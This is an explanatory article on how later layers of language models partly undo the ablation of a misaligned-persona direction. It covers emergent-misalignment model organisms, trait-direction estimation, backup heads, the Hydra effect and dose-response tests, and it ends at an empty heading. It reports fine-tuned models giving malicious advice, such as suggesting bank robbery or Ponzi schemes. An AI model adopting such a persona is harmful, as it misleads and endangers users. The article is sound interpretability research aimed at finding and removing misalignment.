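# Self-repair after removing a misaligned-trait direction from a language model

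## Trait directions, ablation and what the test is meant to show

Self-repair in a neural network is a change in later components that restores part of an effect a researcher has removed from an earlier one. Removal is a standard way to find where a misaligned language model holds a bad disposition. Researchers look for a direction in the model's internal activity whose strength tracks the disposition, delete it while the model runs, and check whether the bad behaviour stops. Work since 2022 has found that later layers can partly make up for such deletions. When they do, the test understates how much the direction matters or points to the wrong layer.

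### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each. That running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the token's original embedding, meaning the vector it starts with, and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input, computes something, and adds the result back in. Attention layers carry information from one token's vector to another's, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each vector separately. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write one step as

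z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where z_l is the stream after layer l, a_l the attention output and m_l the MLP output. After the last layer the model turns the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the logits into probabilities.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so what layer 10 adds is still there at layer 30 unless a layer in between adds its negative. But layers 11 to 30 also take the stream as input, so an edit at layer 10 can change what all of them compute.

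### Misaligned model organisms

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. The apparent intent behind the data matters as well as its content. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course.

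The effect does not require training on code either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. After training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly.

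*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) requires that both the prompt and the harmful content lie outside the training domain, and that the model's behaviour really change rather than its competence decline. A model that learns bad medical advice and then gives more of it does not meet the first requirement.

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known bad disposition so that they can try methods on it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, compared the practice to mouse studies, in which a laboratory creates an example of a disease in order to study it. Making a model organism can take little training. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, made three from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, using bad medical advice, risky financial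 advice and reckless extreme-sports recommendations, with fewer than 400 training updates each. They trained only a small add-on to the weights (a LoRA adapter) and left the original weights frozen, so the original model remains available for comparison.

Fine-tuning does not make every model misaligned. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and scored the shift on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst attainable behaviour. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001, though the adapters may have failed to reach enough of Qwen's unusual architecture. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It also finds that larger models are more susceptible, whereas Domingues and colleagues see no clear relation with size. Findings about the internals of a model organism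 therefore describe a particular model and a training recipe that happened to make it misaligned.

### Estimating a trait direction

A trait direction is a vector in the residual stream whose size tracks a trait, here a misaligned persona. The usual estimate is a difference of means. Haseeb and Tahir took 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer, ran each answer through the organism, and averaged the residual stream over the answer's tokens. They then subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one for each prompt and averaged the 50 differences:

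v = mean over prompts of (h_misaligned − h_aligned)

The procedure yields a separate v for each layer. Dividing v by its length gives a unit vector. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had used the same subtraction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* to find a direction for refusing harmful requests, comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions.

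Subtraction picks up everything that differs between the two sets of answers. If the misaligned answers are also blunter, or mention crime more often, then v partly encodes bluntness or crime. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge this, and treat their direction as something to trace, not as a measure of misalignment. Nadaf's extraction partly fixes the problem. The model reads the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The tokens of the answer are identical, so the difference in their activations must come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf keeps four dimensions per domain instead of one. Even with the answer held fixed, the resulting persona structure overlaps with one built from differences of style, at 0.182 on a scale where chance would give about 0.0016.

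Researchers can also find a persona direction with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into many features, each rarely active. Wang and colleagues used one to find a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o.

However it is found, a direction from one organism should be checked before it is used in another. Soligo and colleagues found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misalignment rose when a direction taken from an insecure-code organism was deleted from a bad-medical-advice organism built on the same base model.

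### Removing the direction

Directional ablation deletes the part of an activation that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. For an activation h and a unit vector v,

h ← h − (h·v)v

The dot product h·v measures how far h extends along v. Multiplying v by that number gives the part of h that lies along v, and the subtraction removes it.

For a two-dimensional example, let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and h = (10, 5). Then h·v = 6 + 4 = 10, the component of h along v is (6, 8), and the ablated activation is (4, −3). Its dot product with v is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so none of the trait signal is left. The component along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is 5 both before and after the edit. The vector v must have unit length because the same formula would subtract four times the correct amount if v were twice as long.

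A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model Nadaf studied), and ablation removes one of them at the layers and token positions the experimenter chooses. Arditi and colleagues applied the formula at every layer and token position, both before and after each MLP, which keeps the model from representing the direction anywhere in its residual stream. They also showed that editing the weights so that no component writes along v gives an identical result. This design is good for testing whether a direction matters at all, but it can't show which layer matters. To find that out, researchers ablate at only one layer or a few.

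Any edit to a network's activations may disrupt its behaviour, so a drop in misalignment means little without a control. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ablated a direction tied to how a Llama model responds to pressure in the prompt. The rate of the behaviour fell by more than half, while ablating a random direction of equal size changed nothing. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies models that abandon a correct first answer, adds a stricter control by repeating the ablation in a model whose candidate direction had already failed validation. If removing that rejected direction also changed the behaviour, the edit would be disrupting the model in some generic way. Because ablation changes the first answers too, the paper compares only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the edit.

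### Scoring the behaviour

Misalignment is a property of whole answers, so each answer has to be graded. In most studies, a second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50, the thresholds used in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) and many other studies. Haseeb and Tahir require a coherence score of at least 70. The coherence floor keeps incoherent answers from being counted as misaligned. It can also mislead in an ablation experiment, because an edit that makes the model's answers incoherent will push them below the floor and lower the misaligned count without changing the model's disposition. Coherence therefore has to be reported alongside misalignment to interpret a drop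 in that count.

The alternative needs no judge. The researcher feeds the model two prewritten answers to the same prompt, one misaligned and one aligned, and records the probability the model assigns to each token. In Haseeb and Tahir's version the score is

S = q(misaligned answer) − q(aligned answer)

where q is the average log-probability per token. If q is −1.2 for the misaligned answer and −1.5 for the aligned one, the margin is +0.3, and the model leans towards the misaligned answer. Across their three organisms, fine-tuning raised this margin by between 0.41 and 0.47 on average over the 50 prompts used to find the direction.

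Nadaf relies mainly on such a margin, partly because the judge in that study used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so a cut-off at 30 mostly counted how often the judge gave one particular score. A margin varies continuously, so it can register small effects. However, it measures the model's preference between two fixed texts rather than what it writes freely, and it can shift because the aligned answer became less likely for some unrelated reason.

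Misalignment rates from different studies are not comparable, because they vary widely with the questions asked and how the answers are judged. Nadaf reports that Betley's team saw misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Haseeb and Tahir's medical model organism had a rate of 26.8% on 168 prompts and 38.9% on nine. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) re-scored identical answers under different judges and different rules for borderline scores, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also found a rate of 5.88% in a Llama model fine-tuned on harmless data about unpopular aesthetic preferences, so a low rate may not reflect a misaligned persona.

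An ablation result is safest as a difference: the same organism, questions, judge and thresholds, with the edit switched on and off.

### Direct effect, total effect and the inference

Suppose the score falls by some amount after an ablation. McGrath and colleagues borrow two definitions from causal inference that separate what such a number might mean. Let Y be the output of interest, such as a logit or a margin, and let Z be the component under study, with value z in the normal run and z′ after the edit. The total effect is

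TE = Y(Z = z′) − Y(Z = z)

with every later component free to respond to the change. The direct effect is

DE = Y(Z = z′, everything else held at its normal value) − Y(Z = z)

and so counts only what the component itself contributes to the output. Say the margin is 8 in the normal run and the component supplies 5 of it directly. With the rest of the network frozen, deleting the component takes the margin to 3, a direct effect of −5. With the network free, later layers might put back 3, and the margin settles at 6. The total effect is then −2.

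An ordinary ablation experiment measures the total effect of removing a direction. Without compensation, this would probably be larger than the direct effect, because the removal can also disrupt what later layers would have computed from the deleted signal. For a trait direction, this indirect effect may make up most of the total. A persona signal in the middle of a network need not favour any particular word. It may instead change what later layers compute, so its direct effect can be small even if the behaviour depends on it entirely. So a small direct effect does not show that a direction is unimportant, and neither does a small total effect if later layers compensate for the removal.

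If removing v stops the behaviour and removing a random direction does not, researchers want to conclude that v carries the behaviour. Arditi and colleagues strengthened the case for their refusal direction by also showing that adding it made models refuse harmless requests. If the behaviour survives, wholly or in part, the trait may lie elsewhere or be spread over many directions, but other explanations are possible. In Nadaf's organism, deleting the persona subspace while the model generated text removed about a third of the misalignment, and the experiment left unclear whether the rest came by other routes or the deletion was too weak.

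Removing v can change what later layers compute, and those layers can add signal along v again. In the two-dimensional example, the ablated activation is (4, −3), which has no signal along v. If the next layer adds (3, 4), the stream becomes (7, 1), and its dot product with v is 4.2 + 0.8 = 5. That layer has restored half the deleted signal, which every later layer then receives. It may have added (3, 4) because the signal was missing, or it may add (3, 4) on every run. A researcher cannot tell which from the ablated run alone. In both cases, a researcher who looks only at the final behaviour will see a weaker effect than the deletion had at the layer where it was made.

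## How self-repair was found and measured in language models

The main measurements of self-repair date from 2022 to 2024. Researchers removed attention heads or whole layers from language models and measured how the score of one particular next token changed. None of these experiments used a misaligned model or removed a trait direction. They show that later components change after a removal, and roughly how much, but not how far this applies to a persona signal.

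An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. At each token, a head gives a weight to every token so far and gathers information mainly from those with high weights (it "attends" to them).

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other one. This averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

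They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Three of them, the name mover heads in layers 9 and 10, carry out the last step by attending to "Mary" and raising the logit of whichever name they attend to. Two negative name mover heads also attend to names but lower their logits.

To check that they had not missed any copies, the team removed all three name movers at once by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. The average keeps the grammar but loses the information about which name is the answer. The logit difference fell by only 5%, and heads that had contributed little before the removal became the main contributors.

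The team picked out eight of these as backup name mover heads, using a cut-off for effect size that they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like the name movers in the normal run, two attend equally to both names, and the last two attend mainly to John. The negative heads changed too, lowering the right name's logit less than before, and one began to raise it.

In the intact model, the name movers make the largest direct contribution to the right answer, but someone judging them by this ablation alone would conclude that they hardly mattered. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step and so favours models that can work without them.

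### The copy-suppression head

One of the two negative heads is head 7 of layer 10, or L10H7, counting both from zero. On ordinary web text, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression*, L10H7 responds when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared. It attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love", and the head lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers deleted everything the head does except this copy suppression, what was left reproduced 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

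Self-repair follows from this without a dedicated mechanism. In the indirect-object task, the name movers push "Mary" up and L10H7 pushes it partly back down. Once the name movers are removed, L10H7 has no confident prediction to suppress, so its downward push disappears too.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair each later head provides. If a head contributes x to the logit difference before the ablation and y after it, then

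share of the head = (y − x) / (sum of y − x over all later heads)

A head that goes from −1.0 to −0.4 has added 0.6. If all the later heads together added 1.5, that head accounts for 40% of the total. In the experiment, the two negative heads together accounted for 39%.

Backup heads attend less to a name that the name movers are predicting, and raise the logits of the names they do attend to. Negative heads attend more to such a name and lower its logit. Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more. The negative heads also compensate for each other. L10H7 normally leaves little for the second negative head, in layer 11, to suppress, so removing L10H7 makes the second head suppress more.

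### The Hydra effect in a larger model

McGrath and colleagues published their study in July 2023, three months before the work on copy suppression. It was then an open question whether backup behaviour was peculiar to one small model and one grammatical task, and dropout during training might have caused it. The study used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla design, which was trained without dropout and still repaired itself.

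The tests used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. Each prompt stops just before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

The researchers first run the model normally. For every attention and MLP layer, they calculate the direct effect of the layer's output at the last token on the logit of the model's leading answer. They do this by passing the output through the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits, while holding the final normalisation at its value from this run.

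They then run the prompt again, replacing one attention layer's output with what that layer produced on a different prompt, a method called resample ablation. Its advantage over replacing the output with zeros is that the network really produces the replacement activation. The result is noisy because it depends on which other prompt supplied the replacement, so they average the results over 15 prompts.

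Finally, they measure the direct effect of each later layer in the ablated run and subtract that layer's direct effect in the normal run. The sum of these differences is the compensatory effect.

In one example, they ablated attention layer 18. The direct effect of attention layer 20 rose substantially, while the other later attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They said the comparison is loose because sometimes only one head grows in importance, and the total effect usually still falls.

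The MLP layers changed too. In the normal run, late MLPs tend to lower the logit of the leading answer, an effect the paper calls erasure. After the ablation, they lowered it less.

As a made-up example of how the two responses combine, suppose the ablated layer had contributed 3.0 to the logit of "baseball". After the ablation, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.6, a gain of 1.1, and the late MLPs' contribution rises from −2.0 to −1.0, a gain of 1.0. Together they restore 2.1 of the lost 3.0, or 70%, so the logit falls by 0.9.

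McGrath and colleagues also found a figure of roughly 70% for layers in the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest. The figure depends heavily on depth. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect, but early layers have almost no direct effect to restore, and the last layers have few layers after them to compensate. Compensation was most regular at layer 23, where the size of the layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation across prompts. Restoration was partial on average at every layer past the 13th. The source of the repair also shifted with depth from attention layers towards MLPs, and at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLPs that were erasing less.

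The researchers had expected the effect of ablating each layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect. For most layers and prompts it was smaller, and the two measures of importance correlated poorly except in the late layers. Ranking components by how much damage their removal does will therefore underrate some important ones.

It is unclear why self-repair would be useful to a model, because nobody removes its layers in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor networks that still work without it.

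### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one attention head at a time instead of a whole layer, and used general text instead of narrow tasks like indirect objects and sports facts. They tested GPT-2, Llama and Pythia, a family of open models trained on a large text collection called The Pile. For most of the models they used a million tokens. They again replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and tracked the logit of the token that actually came next.

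They define self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit and ΔDE the change in the head's own direct effect. If nothing later responds, the two are equal and self-repair is zero. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token and its replacement adds nothing, so that ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

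Measured self-repair can also be negative. This happens when removing a helpful head lowers the logit by more than the head's direct effect, because later components work worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage and set it aside.

A head contributes noticeably on only a small share of tokens, so self-repair was averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. It was found for many heads in the later layers of every model tested, though on average it was incomplete.

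Self-repair varied widely around these averages, even for the same head. It was close to zero on some tokens and larger than the head's entire direct effect on others, in which case removing a head that had been helping made the right answer more likely. Head 14 of layer 20 in Pythia-410M often had a sizeable direct effect, but that effect barely predicted how the logit changed when the head was removed. A fixed rule such as "late heads are repaired by 70%" therefore does not fit this data.

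Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms that each account for some self-repair, and concluded that it was unlikely to have a single clear explanation. But Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) have since argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair reflects a fixed coupling already present before any ablation.

### Repair by normalisation

Before computing its logits, the model applies LayerNorm, which divides the final residual stream by a scale factor S proportional to the stream's length. The simpler RMSNorm in Llama models has the same effect. If an ablation shortens the stream, the model divides by a smaller number, so everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

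The simplest case is a head in the last layer whose removal changes nothing except the final stream. With S the scale factor before the ablation and S′ the one after it, the right token's logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

For example, a token might have a logit of 10, with one head contributing 0.5 of it. If removing that head shortens the stream so that the scale factor drops from 51 to 50, the ratio is 1.02. The first term is then 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The self-repair is 0.19, more than a third of the loss, without any change in the output of later heads or neurons. A 2% change in length can have this much effect because it scales the whole logit, which is 20 times the head's contribution.

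Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream. When a head strongly supports the right token, other components tend to support it too, so the head's output points partly the same way as the rest of the stream. An output taken from unrelated text, as in resample ablation, is unlikely to line up well enough to restore the length. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the tokens where the head mattered most. The normalisation's scale factor fell on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% when they substituted the head's average output, and all of them when they substituted zeros. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the logit of a token that the head had been supporting. Pythia runs the attention and MLP parts of each layer in parallel, so only the normalisation comes after a last-layer head, and any repair has to come from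 there.

They estimate that normalisation accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair. For each token, they divided the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct effect, rather than by the total repair. They capped this ratio between 0 and 100%, because it becomes very large when the direct effect is close to zero, and then took averages, which were near 30% in many layers. They point out that the capped average could partly mean that normalisation restored more than the head had contributed in 30% of cases. Normalisation does contribute substantially to self-repair, but the 30% estimate is too rough to use as a correction factor.

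### Anti-erasure neurons

The second mechanism is the MLP response that McGrath and colleagues had seen, which Rushing and Nanda traced to individual neurons. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, and a later neuron that responds to it adds −0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Removing the early component also removes the neuron's −0.7x, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. The 0.7x difference is self-repair, and it comes entirely from losing the opposing contribution. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. The attention head L10H7 does the same thing.

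This kind of self-repair requires the later neuron to respond to the early component. If both respond only to the same word in the prompt, removing the early component doesn't change the later neuron's activation.

One experiment removed an attention head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and examined the tokens which that layer repaired most. For each token, it identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit in the normal run and lowered it less after the ablation, even though the MLP layer as a whole nearly always supported the correct token. A layer's total effect can therefore hide the neurons that contribute most to self-repair.

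A few neurons account for much of the repair. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but when Rushing and Nanda removed one late head, the most active repairing neuron compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The strongest repairing neurons vary between tokens. For the Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens. They also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the layer shift slightly in one direction or the other, and that these shifts largely cancel out. A researcher therefore can't prevent the repair by finding the repair neurons on one prompt and switching them off everywhere.

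### The iterative-inference hypothesis

Neither mechanism explains the backup heads, which start doing something they had not been doing. Rushing and Nanda offer the iterative-inference hypothesis as a speculative explanation. Under this hypothesis, which goes back to earlier work on other kinds of network, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and many layers reduce whatever error remains in it. Several heads in different layers can then make the same correction. Once one head has made it, that head's output keeps the later ones from repeating it. If a researcher removes the first head, the error stays in the stream and the next capable head corrects it.

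Several observations fit this explanation. Backup name movers copy names in ordinary text, so they do more than replace missing name movers. They also begin to copy names in the indirect-object task when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. Some heads also respond to their own output. When Rushing and Nanda added the output of one head in GPT-2 Medium back into that head's input, its direct effect shrank, and it shrank further as they added more. One would expect this if the output signals that the head's task is already done.

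Other observations do not fit the hypothesis. Heads that perform very basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to be repaired, although the evidence for this is anecdotal. Some tasks also depend on a chain of specialised heads in successive layers. The name movers, for example, need earlier heads to steer them away from "John", and it is hard to see how a network could repeat such a chain at every depth. The hypothesis may therefore hold for only some tasks. Rushing and Nanda also warn that much apparent repair may be a by-product of putting the network into states it never reaches in normal use. They had first assumed that self-repair was a purposeful mechanism, until normalisation turned out to cause part of it.

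Researchers have since seen similar behaviour outside language models. Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, skipped single layers in six models that make predictions from tables of data, and found that later layers generally recovered the lost accuracy unless the skipped layer was the first. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied image classifiers and found that removing all blocks of one type reduced accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the reductions from removing each block alone. They infer that the blocks normally compensate for one another.

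Layers can oppose each other in ordinary runs, without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven language-model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote.

### Removing a component and removing a direction

Ablating a head replaces its entire output, a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Directional ablation removes only one dimension of the residual stream and leaves everything else the heads wrote, so later components may respond quite differently to the two edits.

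One experiment by McDougall and colleagues comes close to testing this. They took the name movers' output, removed only the part along the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit for "Mary", and fed the change to the later heads. Most backup heads hardly reacted, so what keeps them inactive must be mostly in the rest of the name movers' output, which an edit to one direction leaves in place. A trait direction might behave the same way, in which case deleting it would cause less repair than removing the heads that write it. If later layers do read the trait direction itself, the repair could be just as strong. McGrath and colleagues listed as an open question whether features show a Hydra effect at all.

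The effect of normalisation is easier to predict. Directional ablation shortens any vector that has a component along v, because it reduces the squared length by (h·v)². If a tenth of the stream's length lies along v, the ablated stream is about 0.5% shorter, and the next normalisation enlarges what remains by about the same proportion. This can contribute to self-repair only by strengthening other parts of the stream that favour the same answer, because no signal along v is left to enlarge.

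The Hydra and single-head studies also used a different outcome measure, which was how much of a component's direct effect on one token came back. A persona signal may have little direct effect to restore, and Rushing and Nanda say it is unclear whether their mechanisms extend to behaviour that does not show up as a direct effect. The 70% and 30% figures are therefore poor estimates of how much of a trait would survive deleting its direction.

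## Whether later layers react to an ablation or were already opposing the signal

A later component can contribute more after an ablation for two reasons. It may be a backup, which is inactive while a signal is present and activates when the signal is lost. Or it may oppose the signal in every run and have less to oppose once the signal is gone. The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small opposes the signal, while the backup name movers look more like true backups. A researcher can look for opposing components in the intact model but can find a true backup only by removing the signal.

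### Why one deletion cannot tell them apart

Suppose an earlier component writes a signal of size 10, and a later unit writes 0 in the normal run. A researcher deletes the signal, and the later unit now writes 8. A switch would behave this way, but so would a unit that follows the straight line

output = 8 − 0.8s

where s is the size of the signal. The line gives 0 at s = 10 and 8 at s = 0. If the line is right, nothing has switched on. The unit receives a constant push of 8 from elsewhere in the network, and in the normal run the signal cancels it.

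A deletion experiment tests only full signal strength and zero, where a linear response and a switch give the same output. At half strength (s = 5), a linear response would output 4, while a sharp switch would output 0 or 8, depending on its threshold. A gradual switch could also output 4 there, so finding the shape of the response requires testing several intermediate strengths.

The example also shows that a unit with no output in the normal run can still be sensitive to the signal. Its output is 0 because contributions of +8 and −8 cancel, so even a slight weakening of the signal would change it.

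### The case for dormant backups

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the backup heads of GPT-2 Small as dormant components that an ablation activates. They zeroed the three name-mover heads on the indirect-object task. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

Their method scores each remaining head by how much more its removal matters once the name movers are gone:

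score = (effect of removing the head after removing the name movers) − (effect of removing the head alone)

The effect here is how much the model's output distribution changes. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero. This score ranks a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based only on the intact model.

They also prove that such intact-model scores cannot detect some backups. In the network they construct, a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, the same gradient and the same zero effect when removed, so no score built from those three quantities can tell them apart.

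Several controls show that the backup heads carry out the repair. When the team removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for damage to the model, the score ranked the backups slightly worse than chance. About 80% of the backups' growth remained when the team froze the normalisation. When the team removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

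None of this shows that the backups switch on. They already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so they were not fully dormant. Their response grew as the team removed more of the name movers, but that would also happen if the response were linear. The proof does not settle the question either, because a unit that follows the line 8 − 0.8s writes nothing in the normal run and would look dormant too.

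### Turning the signal down by degrees

Ahmad and colleagues measured the points in between, using four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judged whether factual statements were true or false. Every true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. The score was the average logit of the right answer's tokens ("true", "True" and so on) minus the average for the wrong answer's tokens. The team kept only the pairs that the model answered correctly, 478 to 598 per model.

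In each model they found one or two MLP neurons that carry much of the verdict, and they call these the core. Giving the core the activation it has on the partner statement cut the score by 53 to 57%. They then set the core to values in between, along a scale they call the dose, λ:

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the core's activations on the two statements, and Δ is the core's activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the statement being tested. At λ = +1 the core has its normal value. At λ = 0 it has the midpoint value, which does not indicate which of the two statements the model is reading, and at λ = −1 it has the value it takes on the partner statement.

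Take a core neuron with activation 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. When the model reads the true statement, m is 4 and Δ is −4, so doses of +1, 0 and −1 set the neuron to 6, 4 and 2. Rearranging the formula gives the dose of any replacement value v:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Every ordinary ablation can therefore be expressed as a dose on this scale. Setting the example neuron to zero on the true statement is a dose of 2 × 4/(−4) = −2, which goes well past a full reversal. On the false statement Δ is +4, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of +2, which exaggerates the signal that the ablation was meant to remove.

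In other methods, the dose also depends on the data, and the experimenter usually does not know what it was. Replacing an activation with the average over a balanced dataset gives a dose of about 0 on average, but its magnitude reached 5.1 on single pairs. Resampling from another prompt in the same task is about equally likely to leave the signal unchanged or reverse it.

### The nested intervention and the straight line

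Controlling the core is only half of the design. The team also needed to measure what a later unit contributes while the core sits at a given dose, and they did this with two runs:

1. Run the model on a statement with the core held at dose λ, and record the score.
2. Run it again with the core still at λ, but give the later unit the activation it has on the partner statement. To obtain that activation, run the partner with its own core moved equally far from the midpoint, on the opposite side.

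The unit's contribution E is the score from step 1 minus the score from step 2. A positive E means the unit supports the correct verdict, and a negative E means it opposes it. The core has the same dose in both runs, so the damage from disturbing it cancels out. E is a total effect because everything after the unit can still change in response.

Ahmad and colleagues found that E follows an approximately straight line between λ = +1 and λ = −1:

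E(λ) = own + γλ

The term own is what the unit contributes at the neutral dose, using information that reaches it by routes other than the core. It can differ between true and false statements. The slope γ is how strongly the unit depends on the core. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal and weakens along with it. If the signal of 10 in the earlier example is dose 1 and its absence is dose 0, that unit has own = 8 and γ = −8.

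A real example is neuron 8972 in layer 23 of the Llama model. On true statements, its fitted line is E = −0.011 − 0.032λ. It contributes −0.043 in the normal run, −0.011 when the core is neutral and +0.021 when the core is reversed. Neutralising the core therefore weakens the neuron's opposition to the verdict, but the neuron starts to support the verdict only once the core is partly reversed. The counterweights that the team features from the other three models also still oppose the verdict when the core is neutral.

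### How well the line holds

The team chose its units before running any doses. They searched the weights for directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, such as "lie" or "genuine", and found 81 that come after the core. For 68 of them, the slope differed reliably from zero. These 68 respond to the core, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off. The criterion tests only the slope, so it does not show that all 68 respond linearly.

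The team tested the shape of the responses separately. They fitted each unit's line on the doses +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +½ and −½ without refitting. The median error was 9% of the unit's response range, and the lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in the new measurements, depending on the model. A unit that jumped between two levels would have missed its line by about half its range at one of the new doses. For one large counterweight in Mistral, however, the line predicted no better than the unit's average.

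A quadratic through the three original points had about a sixth of the straight line's squared error, and joining neighbouring measurements had about a quarter. The response is therefore smooth and slightly bent, and it levels off at doses beyond −1. Each fitted point is an average over hundreds of statement pairs, so a unit that jumped on every pair, but at a different threshold each time, would still look smooth. The experiment makes a sharp threshold common to all prompts unlikely, but it doesn't rule out switches whose thresholds vary between prompts.

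The weights provide separate evidence that the coupling exists before any ablation. For each later unit, Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core writes with the weights through which the unit reads the residual stream. Units whose reading weights aligned better with the core's vector tended to have steeper slopes. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, ranged from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma. This comparison cannot distinguish a counterweight from a relay. The alignment also correlates with a unit's contribution in the normal run about as well as with its slope, so the result is not specific to the slope. Still, there would be no reason to expect such a correlation if the network reorganised itself only after an ablation.

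The team saw the same responses in the base models. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, the compensating units restored only roughly 6 to 11% of the score that disturbing the core had removed, and in the base versions 11 to 27%. The Hydra study's figure of about 70% for middle layers came from a different measure, but the gap is large enough to doubt that the counterweights on this list would explain most of the repair in that study.

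### The backup heads on the same scale

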